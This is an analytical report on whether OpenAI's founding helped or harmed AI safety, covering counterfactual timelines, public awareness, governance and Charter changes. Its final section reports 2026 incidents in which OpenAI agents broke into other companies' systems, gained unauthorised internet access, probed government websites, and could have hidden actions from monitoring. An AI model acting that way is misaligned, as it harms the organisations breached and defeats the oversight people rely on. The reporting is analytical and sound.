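Yudkowsky and Nate Soares dispute the argument itself in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think intelligence probably has thresholds, so steady growth in computing power could still produce a sudden change in what AI can do. Like Alexander in 2015, they cite human evolution, which happened far too quickly for other animals to adapt. An AI that needed much of the world's computing power might also design better algorithms and chips, making way for a thousand faster successors. There is plenty of room to improve efficiency, since a modern data centre uses as much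 power as a small city, and a human about as much as a large light bulb.

They also point out that training a system can take far more hardware than running it. For example, if a company trains an AI on 100,000 chips and each copy needs only ten to run, it can start 10,000 copies on the day training ends. Starting early does not prevent this kind of overhang.

New ideas can create an overhang too. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, said in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that a new technique often leaves computing power, data and easy efficiency improvements waiting to be used. His example was reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI went from o1-preview, its first such model, in September 2024 to the much stronger o3 in April 2025. Companies had already been spending heavily on language models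 for years, but there was still room for a rapid jump.

Christiano made a related argument about ideas. If AI agents built on language models were weak only because hardly anyone had worked on them, he thought the neglect would create "dry tinder". Once agents became profitable, money would rush in and companies would quickly find all the easy improvements. Working on agents earlier would use up those improvements gradually and slow progress later. This argument is more convincing than the hardware version in one respect, because companies can't manufacture more easy improvements as they can hardware. But finding one improvement can reveal several others.

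### Two imaginary worlds

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher who once worked at MIRI, defended OpenAI in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*, saying that it had been net positive and that people were vilifying it too much. A reader replied on LessWrong that whether OpenAI had been net positive depended mostly on what determines when AGI arrives, and described two deliberately oversimplified worlds.

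In one scenario, AGI arrives when the steadily falling price of computing power gets low enough, and nothing else affects the timing. OpenAI's capabilities research is then simply good, because it gives people GPT-3 and GPT-4 earlier without bringing AGI any sooner. Researchers have something to study, and the public gets some warning.

In the other world, only ideas matter. Researchers have to complete a series of steps, roughly in order, and each takes a certain amount of time. Some steps are inventions, such as RLHF or the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Others are bets on size, such as building GPT-3 after GPT-2. By taking a step early, OpenAI brings forward every later step, including AGI. It also attracts more people to the field by showing them what is possible. OpenAI deserves no credit in this world for alerting the public with ChatGPT, because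 someone would have released a similar product anyway, with the same amount of time left before AGI.

The reader knew that neither world is real, since a company can often make up for weak ideas with more computing power, or for limited computing power with better ideas. He thought the real world was closer to the one in which ideas matter, so he concluded that OpenAI had mostly done harm.

He guessed that without OpenAI, the world would have got something like ChatGPT 3 to 7 years later. He thought few organisations could have built GPT-3 or invested in RLHF when OpenAI did, and even fewer would have wanted to. He chose ChatGPT as his marker because its release was when the world noticed how powerful language models had become. After that, building better models was an obvious thing to try, so he didn't expect another three years to pass before someone matched GPT-4. He called his estimate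 "eyeballing" and asked for better estimates.

### How close Google was

Another participant in the same discussion thought Google and other companies had been about six months away from releasing similar products, while the lowest estimate on the other side was about three years.

Google had the technology. Its researchers invented the transformer in 2017 and described a chatbot called Meena in January 2020, before GPT-3 was released. Google announced a stronger chatbot, LaMDA, in May 2021. In April 2022 it presented PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, about three times as many as GPT-3. It opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT was released.

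Two of the engineers behind Google's chatbots left in 2021 to found Character.AI, which opened its chatbot to the public in September 2022. This is probably the best evidence for the defense, because they began working on chatbots before GPT-3 and released theirs two months before ChatGPT.

The other dates help a defender less than they seem to. Google released Bard in response to ChatGPT, so the date shows how fast Google could move under pressure, not when it would have moved by itself. The reader who guessed 3 to 7 years acknowledged that PaLM was probably the best language model in the world for a while and that Google still kept it out of its products, but he didn't expect such restraint to last. Google also built PaLM two years after GPT-3 had shown that very large models were worth the money.

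According to henryaj, in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, Anthropic gave a few people private access to the first version of its chatbot, Claude, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. But former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic and brought their experience with them, so Claude doesn't show what would have happened if OpenAI had never existed.

Lenny Bogdonoff, who was at OpenAI when ChatGPT launched, worked on WebGPT, whose chat interface later became the basis of ChatGPT. In a passage quoted by New Savanna (2026), he recalls that most of his colleagues didn't realise how important the interface was. It was one of several they were trying, along with tools for completing computer code. If people who had both the model and the interface could miss the product, another company might have missed it for longer.

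### Who else would have paid for GPT-3

henryaj also raised a more basic objection in 2026. It isn't obvious, he wrote, that anyone else was spending millions of dollars on training language models at the time, or wanted to. Like the critics of 2021, he blamed the research on how performance improves with scale, which he credited to people worried about AI. He thought nobody would have risked hundreds of millions of dollars on training without it.

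He relied on the journalist Karen Hao's account of how OpenAI decided to build GPT-3. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips, and Dario Amodei wanted to use all of them for one language model. Many OpenAI researchers doubted this would work, and some preferred to increase the size more gradually. Amodei insisted, and other leaders backed him. If the decision was controversial even at the company most committed to large models, it is hard to argue that some other company was bound to make it the same year.

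The objection goes a little too far, because other companies were already building larger models before GPT-3. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters. Google released a language model with 11 billion in October 2019, and Microsoft announced one with 17 billion in February 2020. GPT-2 may have encouraged these companies, but OpenAI's next step was larger than theirs. GPT-3 was ten times as large as Microsoft's model.

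Henryaj compares the situation to that of the physicist Leo Szilard, who realised in the 1930s that a nuclear chain reaction could power a bomb. Szilard kept the idea quiet and urged other scientists to do the same. He pushed the American government to build the bomb only when he had reason to fear that Germany was building one. Henryaj thinks people worried about AI skipped the quiet stage and went straight to building.

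The comparison is fair to Szilard but may be too hard on the others. He had a specific discovery to hide, whereas the idea of training a bigger neural network on more text was already familiar. But OpenAI could have withheld the evidence that it worked so well, which it published in 2020.

### Computing power or ideas

Recent events don't fit either of the two imaginary worlds very well. McGrew said that reasoning methods OpenAI had worked on for years spread to Google, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek within a few months. Henryaj reported that by 2026 a Chinese laboratory had released an open model nearly as good as Anthropic's Opus 4.8 for a fraction of the price. Both examples suggest that good ideas matter a lot and that competitors can copy them quickly once someone has shown they work, which increases the downside of being the company that shows it.

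Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* says Google has almost as much AI chip capacity as Microsoft and Amazon combined, along with many strong researchers, but names OpenAI and Anthropic as the two companies defining the course of AI. This suggests that computing power alone doesn't determine which company leads, though it could still determine when the leading companies as a group reach a given level of capability.

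The two causes are also hard to separate, because researchers need computing power to find and test ideas. DeepMind trained more than 400 language models to work out the best balance between a model's size and the amount of training text. The result, known as the Chinchilla scaling law, counts as an idea, but a group with few chips couldn't have found it.

A more serious problem is that the two-worlds model treats the supply of computing power as something OpenAI couldn't affect. When OpenAI started, the world had many more chips than anyone was using for language models, but companies had no reason to spend a fortune on them. GPT-3 and ChatGPT gave them one, and they bought all the chips they could get and paid for more. By 2026 the surplus had turned into a shortage. If computing power now sets the date of AGI, OpenAI has helped bring that date forward by increasing demand for chips. Showing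 that hardware matters more than ideas is therefore a much weaker defense of OpenAI than expected.

### How much good the defense has to find

Christiano's comment gives the other number needed to estimate the harm, his guess that bringing powerful AI forward by one year lowers humanity's chance of survival by less than one percentage point.

Christiano gave this figure while discussing people who care mainly about those alive today. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, a little under 1%. If powerful AI could soon prevent most deaths, a year's delay would be about as bad for these people as a one-percentage-point drop in the chance of survival, so they might welcome some acceleration of AI. A reader objected that extinction would also prevent every future generation from existing. Christiano cared about those generations too, which is partly why he judged OpenAI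 more harshly than its staff did.

Neither he nor the reader with the two-worlds model multiplied the two guesses together. Doing so requires a third number, because the guess of 3 to 7 years was about ChatGPT, not AGI. If ChatGPT had come five years later, companies would have had cheaper computers and might have gotten from there to AGI faster, so only part of the delay might have carried over to AGI. None of it would have if the falling price of computing power sets the date of AGI, and all of it would have if ideas do. If *d* is the delay to ChatGPT in years, *s* is the share that carries over, and *r* is the loss of survival chances per year in percentage points, then the harm is *d* × *s* × *r*. OpenAI is net positive only if it has done more good than that in other ways.

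The table uses Christiano's upper limit of one point a year, an invented lower figure of 0.2, and the two points used earlier for Open Philanthropy's grant.

| Delay to ChatGPT without OpenAI | Share carried over to AGI | Good needed at 0.2 points a year | Good needed at 1 point a year | Good needed at 2 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | All | 0.1 points | 0.5 points | 1 point |
| 3 years | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
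| 3 years | Half | 0.3 points | 1.5 points | 3 points |
| 3 years | All | 0.6 points | 3 points | 6 points |
| 7 years | Half | 0.7 points | 3.5 points | 7 points |
| 7 years | All | 1.4 points | 7 points | 14 points |

The evidence about Google and Character.AI suggests that seven years is too long, and the unusual size of the bet on GPT-3 suggests that six months is too short. A delay of one to three years seems more likely. If half of that delay carried over to AGI, OpenAI brought AGI forward by 6 to 18 months, which overlaps the lower part of Greenblatt's range. To offset that at Christiano's upper limit, a defender has to find a benefit of 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points.

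Even one percentage point matters, because 1% of 8 billion people is 80 million lives. In the earlier example, a substantial increase in OpenAI's alignment work was worth only 0.1 points, so it would take 5 to 15 benefits of that size to make up for the lost time.

OpenAI's founding is much easier to defend using the figures at the top of the table than those at the bottom. Critch put humanity's chance of surviving the next 50 years at around 20%. Suppose a defender shares his estimate but accepts that OpenAI lost the world seven years, and that each lost year lowered the chance of survival by one percentage point. The defender would then have to credit OpenAI's other effects with more than a third of that 20%.

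## Making the public aware of AI risk

The main benefit Critch saw in OpenAI was a better-informed public. He argued in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* that its products were useful enough for people to adopt but made enough mistakes to get people thinking. People who had only discussed AI in the abstract now had something concrete to argue about.

Critch also praised OpenAI's public testimony, especially to Congress. He thought it had helped humanity confront the danger, compared both with OpenAI restricting its products and statements and with "OpenAI not existing at all". That last comparison makes his post a defense of the founding, but one made in hindsight, because it relies on products that came years later. The founders' 2015 announcement included no plan to alert the public with a chatbot.

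### A defense from a pessimist

Critch expected AGI within ten years and gave humanity a 20% chance of surviving the next 50 years. He put the chance below 10% without a major international effort to control how people use AI, so more than half of the 20% must come from futures in which governments make that effort. He thought an adequate effort was unlikely but worth pursuing.

He was less worried than most of the AI-risk community about a single AI escaping human control, which he thought had a 15% to 25% chance of causing extinction. He gave about a 50% chance to a slower disaster in which each AI system obeys its owner, but people still gradually lose control of the world economy and are killed by some mix of pollution, exhausted resources and war. Alignment research can't prevent this by itself, since the systems already do as they are told. Societies would have to agree on rules, which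 they can hardly do until most people take AI risk seriously.

Critch was an early signatory of the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems, and he wanted regulators to stop Microsoft from training large models at all. But he thought OpenAI drew more criticism than other companies because its products and statements gave people so much to criticise. He called this "shooting the messenger" and feared it would lead other companies to say less.

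One reader found it odd that Critch judged Microsoft so much more harshly than OpenAI. Microsoft could release its Bing chatbot only because OpenAI had partnered with it, and the reader thought Microsoft's behaviour had been fairly predictable. Critch had raised his estimate of the danger from a single uncontrolled AI from 10–15% to 15–25% after watching what Microsoft did. He may have learned how careless big companies already were, in which case the partnership revealed an existing danger. His larger worry is harder to reconcile with his praise of OpenAI. If humanity is most likely to be destroyed by many competing AI systems that nobody governs, a company that brought in more competitors bears some responsibility for that danger.

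### ChatGPT as a warning

A reader who agreed with Critch wrote that ChatGPT had been "by far, the best thing" to happen to the discussion of AI risk since the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays from the late 2000s. In this reader's view, a vast number of people had stopped thinking of AI as science fiction. They could see for themselves that a company could try to make a chatbot behave and still fail, which the reader thought illustrated the alignment problem better than any thought experiment. The reader had once found it plausible that the public would take the danger seriously only when it was too late to act, but now thought that might be wrong.

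Someone asked whether Microsoft deserved even more praise by this logic, because its chatbot had behaved much worse. The reader disagreed, arguing that Bing's chatbot was so obviously rushed that people could blame Microsoft, whereas ChatGPT looked like a serious attempt at safety that still often failed. The reader said they had not checked this impression with anyone outside the field.

The LessWrong post *Briefly how I've updated since ChatGPT* described OpenAI's strategy as deploying AI early to lengthen the time between the world taking AI seriously and people losing control of it. The author had come to think this was "less crazy" than it had seemed, because rivals would have rushed to catch up with the first such product whenever it appeared, and a bigger overhang might have made a later rush worse.

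One objection is that the public might have been warned anyway. A reader passed on an argument from a private discussion, in which a critic distinguished between a good effect that follows from an act and a good effect that wouldn't have happened without it. Suppose ChatGPT comes out in 2022 and AGI arrives in 2032. Without OpenAI, a similar chatbot might have come out in 2025 and AGI might have arrived in 2035. The public gets ten years' warning in both cases. ChatGPT does alert people in the first case, but OpenAI gives them no extra time to respond, and AGI arrives three years sooner.

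The reader who passed this on agreed with the distinction but thought OpenAI might still have made a difference. ChatGPT, Bing's chatbot and GPT-4 came out within four months of one another, and the speed itself was alarming. If Google and others had released similar products more slowly, people might have got used to each one without becoming frightened. This is a reasonable guess about psychology, but if it is right, the public was alarmed by the same rush that critics blame OpenAI for starting.

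### The money that came with the alarm

Investors also learned from ChatGPT's release that AI was worth a great deal of money. Another of Critch's readers agreed that ChatGPT had raised awareness but pointed out that most of the new investment went into making AI more powerful. Someone asked in reply whether the public could have become concerned without the excitement about AI, since that excitement was much of what worried people. On this view, the boom was bound to come eventually, and it was better for it to come early, with more time left to bring it under control.

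The boom also spread to other countries and companies. A commenter on Akash's post *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* called ChatGPT compelling proof that investing heavily in AI would pay off. The commenter also said a professor at Peking University had just told a Chinese political conference that the country should go all in to beat America to AGI. In early 2023, Musk was looking to start a new AI company, reportedly because he found ChatGPT too "woke".

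*AI #16*, an issue of Zvi's weekly newsletter, quotes Altman as saying that he lost the most sleep over the idea that "we already have done something really bad by launching ChatGPT". Zvi thought this worry was misplaced, unless Altman meant that ChatGPT had got everyone excited about AI. Founding OpenAI and choosing its general direction seemed to Zvi more likely to have been mistakes.

A defender can't treat the investment as inevitable and the public concern as OpenAI's achievement, because both followed from the same product.

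### Starting the useful years earlier

Kaj Sotala, a writer who once did research for MIRI, replied to the reader who had guessed that the world would have had 3 to 7 more years without OpenAI. He questioned whether researchers could have used those years. Before language models, people who wrote about alignment tended to assume that an AGI would work more like a computer program than a human mind and would relentlessly pursue some goal. Sotala thought language models had made several of these assumptions look wrong. For example, an old thought experiment imagines a machine that grants a wish disastrously because it doesn't understand what the wisher meant, but a machine guided by a language model probably would understand.

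Sotala concluded that most alignment research done without an understanding of language models would have been a dead end. If so, extra years before GPT-3 would have helped little, and the important period is between when researchers can make real progress and when AGI arrives. The other reader called this "preparation time", and Sotala agreed with the description. OpenAI could have made AGI arrive sooner and still given researchers longer to prepare, provided it sped up the arrival of language models by even more.

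The table shows how this could happen, using invented dates for AGI and for the world without OpenAI. In every case, researchers get something worth studying in 2020, with OpenAI's GPT-3, and AGI arrives in 2032.

| Without OpenAI | Useful language models | AGI | Preparation time | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models come much later, AGI a little later | 2025 | 2034 | 9 years | Adds 3 years |
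| Both come equally late | 2023 | 2035 | 12 years | No change |
| Language models come a little later, AGI much later | 2022 | 2036 | 14 years | Removes 2 years |

Sotala hoped the first row was true. The last row could be true if investors' excitement about language models sped up the rest of AI more than OpenAI had sped up language models. The other reader thought the middle row was closest to reality, because language models are impressive and practical enough to drive AGI development, and AGI then follows after a fairly predictable interval.

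These figures count work done before language models as worthless, but even Sotala said only that most of it was a dead end. Suppose a year of earlier work is worth a fraction *w* of a later year. If OpenAI brought useful language models forward by *a* years and AGI by *b* years, it changed the useful preparation time by

*a*(1 − *w*) − *b*.

In the first row, *a* is 5 and *b* is 2, so OpenAI helped if a year of early work is worth less than 60% of a year of later work. In the middle row, OpenAI did harm if early work has any value.

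The history of alignment research gives some support to each side. The 2017 work on RLHF came three years before GPT-3, so early work wasn't useless. But methods such as debate needed much larger models, so more time with small ones would not have been enough.

This argument is also a weaker defense of ChatGPT than of GPT-3. Outside researchers could already pay to use OpenAI's models before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and one of Critch's critics said that safety researchers were doing good work on them. The critic accepted that ChatGPT had helped a little, but didn't think it had changed much about what researchers did. A company that offered its models to researchers and never launched a free chatbot would have provided most of the preparation time while causing much less of the boom, although it would also have done far less to alert the public.

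Sotala developed a more serious doubt in 2025, after reading an essay by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who expects the most dangerous AI to have a more brain-like design than language models do. Sotala wrote that the way language models are had "lulled [him] into a false sense of safety", and that the discussion had focused so much on AGI descended from them that he had stopped thinking about other kinds. If Byrnes is right, some of what researchers have learned from language models may turn out to be a dead end too, and OpenAI would have gotten people started on the wrong problem.

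### What the public and governments did

Six days after Critch's post, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected scientists in the field. Zvi covered both the post and the statement in his newsletter *AI #14*, and called the statement "one very good sentence".

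Company leaders had never said this together so plainly. But signing did not require them to slow down. One of Critch's readers had noted that very few OpenAI employees and nobody from Anthropic had signed the March letter, which did ask for a pause.

The timing of a shift in public opinion roughly fits Critch's argument. In Pew Research Center surveys, 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in 2021, and 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out. By August 2023, 52% were. These surveys are much better evidence than a single poll taken after the launch, but Pew asked about AI in daily life, so people may have been thinking of their jobs or their privacy.

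Polls about human extinction also found widespread worry. Odd anon, a user of an effective altruism forum, cited an Ipsos poll in which 70% of Trump voters and 60% of Biden voters agreed that uncontrollable effects of AI might put humankind's future at risk. In another poll, 31% of Republicans and 21% of Democrats were very worried that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Voters in both parties shared the concern, which should make it easier to pass laws. But agreeing with a pollster takes little effort, and neither result shows how many people would base their vote on the issue.

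Governments responded quickly at first. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. The next month Britain held an international summit on AI safety, where 28 countries, including America and China, acknowledged that the most advanced systems could cause catastrophic harm. Britain also set up the institute where Irving now works. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

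Laws have lasted better. The European Union's AI Act took effect in stages from 2024, and a California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. ChatGPT was only partly responsible for the European law, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021, before ChatGPT's release. It had much more influence on the law's rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, because legislators worked out most of them after the release.

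As of October 2026, governments have not agreed on binding international limits on how powerful an AI anyone may build. Critch thought humanity would probably need a major international effort to survive, and publishing safety plans is much less than that.

### How much the timing was worth

The formula for preparation time also applies to public awareness if *a* is how much sooner the public took notice and *w* is the value of a year before that relative to a year after it. Suppose that without OpenAI a similar chatbot would have come out two years later and AGI would have come one year later, which is in the middle of the range that seemed most likely earlier in this report. In that case, OpenAI added one year of public awareness and removed two years of obscurity. That was worthwhile if a year of obscurity is worth less than half as much as a year of awareness.

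That is easy to believe for politics. Governments did almost nothing about extinction risk before 2023, so losing two more years of inaction would have mattered little. Alignment researchers had more to lose, since they could work without the public's attention.

Critch's figures allow a rough estimate of how much the politics would have to improve. Suppose, to add one invented number, that humanity would have a 90% chance of surviving with adequate regulation and a 10% chance without it. His overall 20% chance of survival then implies about a one in eight chance that governments will regulate AI adequately. Each percentage point added to that chance raises the chance of survival by 0.8 points. To offset the 0.5 to 1.5 points that OpenAI may have taken off the chance of survival by speeding up AI, the earlier warning would have to raise the chance of adequate regulation by about 0.6 to 1.9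 points.

That is a small change in political odds, which makes Critch's defense more plausible than it first sounds. His pessimism also strengthens it, because a slightly better chance of regulation is worth more if things look worse without it. But the same calculation counts against OpenAI if the boom made regulation harder to achieve. The companies that grew rich after ChatGPT now have far more money for lobbying, and governments have more reason to fear falling behind other countries.

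A later warning might also have been stronger. ChatGPT made silly mistakes in 2022, and many people concluded that AI was overrated. If the first chatbot most people used had been as capable as the models of 2025, it might have frightened them into doing more about AI risk, though they would have had less time.

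## Whether another company in OpenAI's place would have been worse

If somebody else would have built something like ChatGPT anyway, it matters how careful they would have been. Some of OpenAI's defenders think another company was bound to take its place if it hadn't existed, and that founders who fear AI behave better than the likely substitutes would have. If they are right, OpenAI's founding had a benefit to weigh against the lost time.

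Karnofsky made this argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2023, guessing that OpenAI was much more interested in the risks of advanced AI than the company that would otherwise exist in its place. He didn't describe that company or explain how OpenAI's greater interest changed what it did.

He made a broader version of the argument in a later 80,000 Hours interview, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, while working at Anthropic. He thinks many people in AI don't believe in the risks or don't mind them, so if everyone worried about AI left the field, the rest would eagerly fill the gap and progress would slow only slightly. He rejects the idea that everyone in AI would like to slow down and keeps going only because the others do. He compared the situation to being in the wilderness with tigers that are trying to kill you, where trying to kill the tigers wouldn't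 betray anyone's cooperation.

His interviewer, Wiblin, noted that outside critics worry Anthropic encourages racing by staying at the frontier, which could cancel out much or all of the good its research does. A LessWrong commenter raised a different objection, that this kind of defense assumes no one will do anything more after one company exits, when people who wanted the race to end could then try to get the next company to exit too. The commenter also thought each company has more reason to invest in safety when fewer are racing, because it keeps more of the benefit.

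Karnofsky's argument fits the 2020s better than 2015. When OpenAI started, DeepMind was almost the only large company openly trying to build AGI, and most of today's eager competitors entered the field after GPT-3 or ChatGPT came out.

### Achiam's thread

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, published a much warmer version of this defense on Twitter on 24 November 2023, days after Altman returned as chief executive. He called Altman's record on safety far from perfect, but better by a huge margin than "the next-most-likely outcomes". He disclosed that he worked at OpenAI and stood to gain financially from its success.

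Achiam had once opposed selling AI at all. In 2019 he was a "strong No" whenever colleagues discussed it because he feared what the incentives would do to the company. The next year he told Altman in front of other staff that releasing something was a terrible idea. He thought a normal chief executive would have fired him for this, but Altman asked for his advice.

He changed his mind partly because OpenAI learned so much about safety from releasing its models. He had also come to see safety as "a negotiation between stakeholders about acceptable risk". Everyone affected by AI is a stakeholder, and people can't negotiate over something they don't know about. He credited Altman with bringing the public into that discussion, and said this made him feel more relaxed about the future.

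This definition works well for harms that people can notice and correct, such as a chatbot's bad medical advice. It works less well for extinction, which one company could impose on everybody else and nobody could renegotiate afterwards. Someone replied to Achiam that Altman had said AGI might mean "lights out for everyone", and asked whether people should just not build it.

Someone else asked which outcomes Achiam considered next most likely, and his whole comparison depends on the answer. That week, the obvious alternative was that most of OpenAI's staff would follow Altman to Microsoft, as they had threatened. A defender of Altman could reasonably prefer OpenAI to that, but this is different from comparing OpenAI with a company that might have existed if nobody had founded OpenAI in 2015.

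### The 90th percentile

The LessWrong reader who guessed that OpenAI had lost the world 3 to 7 years also compared it with the companies that might have tried to build AGI in its place. He thought OpenAI was better than perhaps 90% of them, but still concluded that it had done more harm than good.

He gave OpenAI credit for its partly nonprofit structure and its 2018 Charter, including the promise to stop competing with a safer project and assist it instead. He also liked that it published its thinking about extinction and superintelligence and kept GPT-4's technical details secret. He gave it no credit for releasing its models to the public, which Critch and Achiam valued most, because he thought nearly any company with an impressive and useful technology would sell it.

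Critch also liked the Charter, for a more practical reason. He argued in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* that it put tremendous pressure on OpenAI because staff and the public could hold the company to it.

Even Soares, who then ran MIRI, praised parts of OpenAI's February 2023 plan, *Planning for AGI and Beyond*. Altman sent him a draft, and Soares later published his comments on it. He called the promise to assist a safer project "really cool" and the cap on investors' returns "also rad". He wrote "hooray" in response to Altman's statement that OpenAI would act as if the risks were existential.

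But Soares doubted that releasing a series of weak systems would prepare anyone for a dangerous one, and suspected that the argument was a rationalization for doing enjoyable capabilities work. He thought Altman had reworded parts of the plan to allow for Soares's views but hadn't changed his mind on the important disagreements. When Soares published his comments, he added blunter ones, including that OpenAI seemed "on track to get everyone killed".

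A company that is better than 90% of the alternatives could be slightly better or vastly better. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a company causing a catastrophe if it were the first to build powerful AI ranges evenly from 20% to 30% across the possible companies. The average chance is 25%, and a company safer than 90% of the others has a 21% chance, four percentage points below the average. If the range is 10% to 60%, the average is 35% and a company with the same rank has a 15% chance, 20 points below the average.

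That advantage matters only if OpenAI builds the decisive system. If the chance of this is one in four, the expected advantage is only a quarter as large. The table shows how much safer OpenAI would have to be than the company that would have taken its place to offset the risk it added by speeding up AI. The first two rows use the range from the earlier discussion of acceleration, and the last two use the reader's 3 to 7 years at one percentage point a year.

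| Risk added by speeding up AI | If OpenAI has a 1 in 2 chance of building the decisive system | If it has a 1 in 4 chance | If it has a 1 in 10 chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 1 point safer | 2 points safer | 5 points safer |
| 1.5 points | 3 points safer | 6 points safer | 15 points safer |
| 3 points | 6 points safer | 12 points safer | 30 points safer |
| 7 points | 14 points safer | 28 points safer | 70 points safer |

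If the chance is one in four, a company that is four points safer reduces risk by one point on average, which makes up for 0.5 points of added risk but not 1.5. At the same odds, a company that is 20 points safer makes up for three lost years but not seven. So a reader could consistently think that OpenAI was much better than most alternatives and that the world would have been safer without it.

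These figures are based on assumptions that favor OpenAI, namely that a substitute would certainly have appeared and would have been just as likely to win.

### What became of the Charter and the nonprofit

The reader, Critch and Soares all wrote in 2023, and OpenAI has since changed much of what they praised.

Two promises in OpenAI's Charter are in tension. OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safer project, then says it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to do its job, because policy work and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient. The reader who gave OpenAI credit for the first promise also noted that it left "a lot of wiggle-room" over which competitors count as safe.

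In April 2026 Altman published a new set of principles, which Euronews (2026) noted don't mention stepping aside. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles*, he did write that OpenAI might at some point need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve safety problems before going further. He also reserved the right to change course. The Charter, which contains the promise to step aside, was still on OpenAI's website that June, so the company hasn't formally withdrawn it.

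As far as outsiders know, OpenAI has never used the clause. The obvious company for it to help is Anthropic, which some of OpenAI's most safety-minded employees founded. By 2026 the two companies were still competing hard, and Second Thoughts considered the contest too close to call.

The cap on returns that Soares liked is gone. Under the old structure, Microsoft could earn at most 100 times its first investment. Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission* explains that investors put in $6.6 billion in late 2024 on the condition that their money would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more ordinary business with no limit on profits.

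In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have left its nonprofit with a minority stake and little control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware refused to accept this, and in October 2025 they agreed to a different plan. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, owns about a quarter of the company and can appoint and dismiss its directors. The foundation's safety committee can block the release of a model, and the foundation's mission takes priority over profit in decisions about safety and security.

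The foundation gave up its exclusive claim to control AGI once OpenAI builds it. The company can now sell AGI like any other product, and so can Microsoft, whose rights to the technology run until 2032. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who had campaigned against the first plan, thought the result was a lot better than where OpenAI had been heading, but "in some sense a catastrophe" compared with what the founders promised in 2015. He also worried that the safety committee, which had four part-time members and no permanent staff, might not have the nerve to block a product worth billions.

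A year later, critics of the deal published *OpenAI Report Card*, which grades the company on its obligations. They found that the company had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". Nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. Christiano, the second director who does not, joined about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second.

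Most companies that could have taken OpenAI's place would not have had a nonprofit. The attorneys general could force concessions in 2025 only because the founders had set up a charity in 2015, and this is probably the best evidence that the founding left the world with a better company than it would otherwise have had. The people who chose that structure deserve credit for it, but it is harder to credit the same people for 2024, when OpenAI's management tried to reduce the nonprofit to a shareholder.

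Some smaller changes also count against OpenAI. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that in April 2025 the company stopped checking new models before release for their ability to manipulate people on a large scale. The new framework also let OpenAI relax some of its own requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without similar safeguards, which is nearly the opposite of stepping aside.

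OpenAI also dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing for 2024, but I would give this less weight. The mission in its policy agenda (OpenAI, 2026), to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", is the same as in the 2018 Charter, which also stated the mission without the word "safely".

### Break-ins and pauses in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. During the test, hundreds of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then reviewed what its other agents had been doing. By October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

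OpenAI's founders feared losing control of AI, yet the company they built lost control of some of its own systems. Nobody reported a catastrophe, but the incidents count against the idea that people worried about AI risk will run a company more carefully than others would.

OpenAI's response was better. It paused its frontier training and moved resources towards safety, as *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August. In September it paused the training of its most capable models again. The Straits Times links this pause to a research model that got internet access it wasn't supposed to have, while KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* links it to agents that had probed government websites. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within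 its authorised limits in tests.

Altman also supported a slower pace in public. He agreed with Dario Amodei's call that September to pace the development of the most advanced AI. On 23 September he told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down and that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*).

During the pause, OpenAI had its own agents try to escape, and it fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI safety groups, said a trial review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired everything that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified the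 repairs.

The pauses set OpenAI back somewhat, and a company that cared only about winning might have kept going. But together they lasted only about three weeks. Even if each week of pause delayed AGI by a week, the pauses would have offset only 4% to 12% of the 6 to 18 months by which OpenAI may have brought AGI forward.

Altman and Brockman went further on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, where they proposed shared safety standards and wrote that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They still believed that building smarter AI was imperative and that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. Altman had made much the same case to Musk in 2015.

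### How the other companies compare

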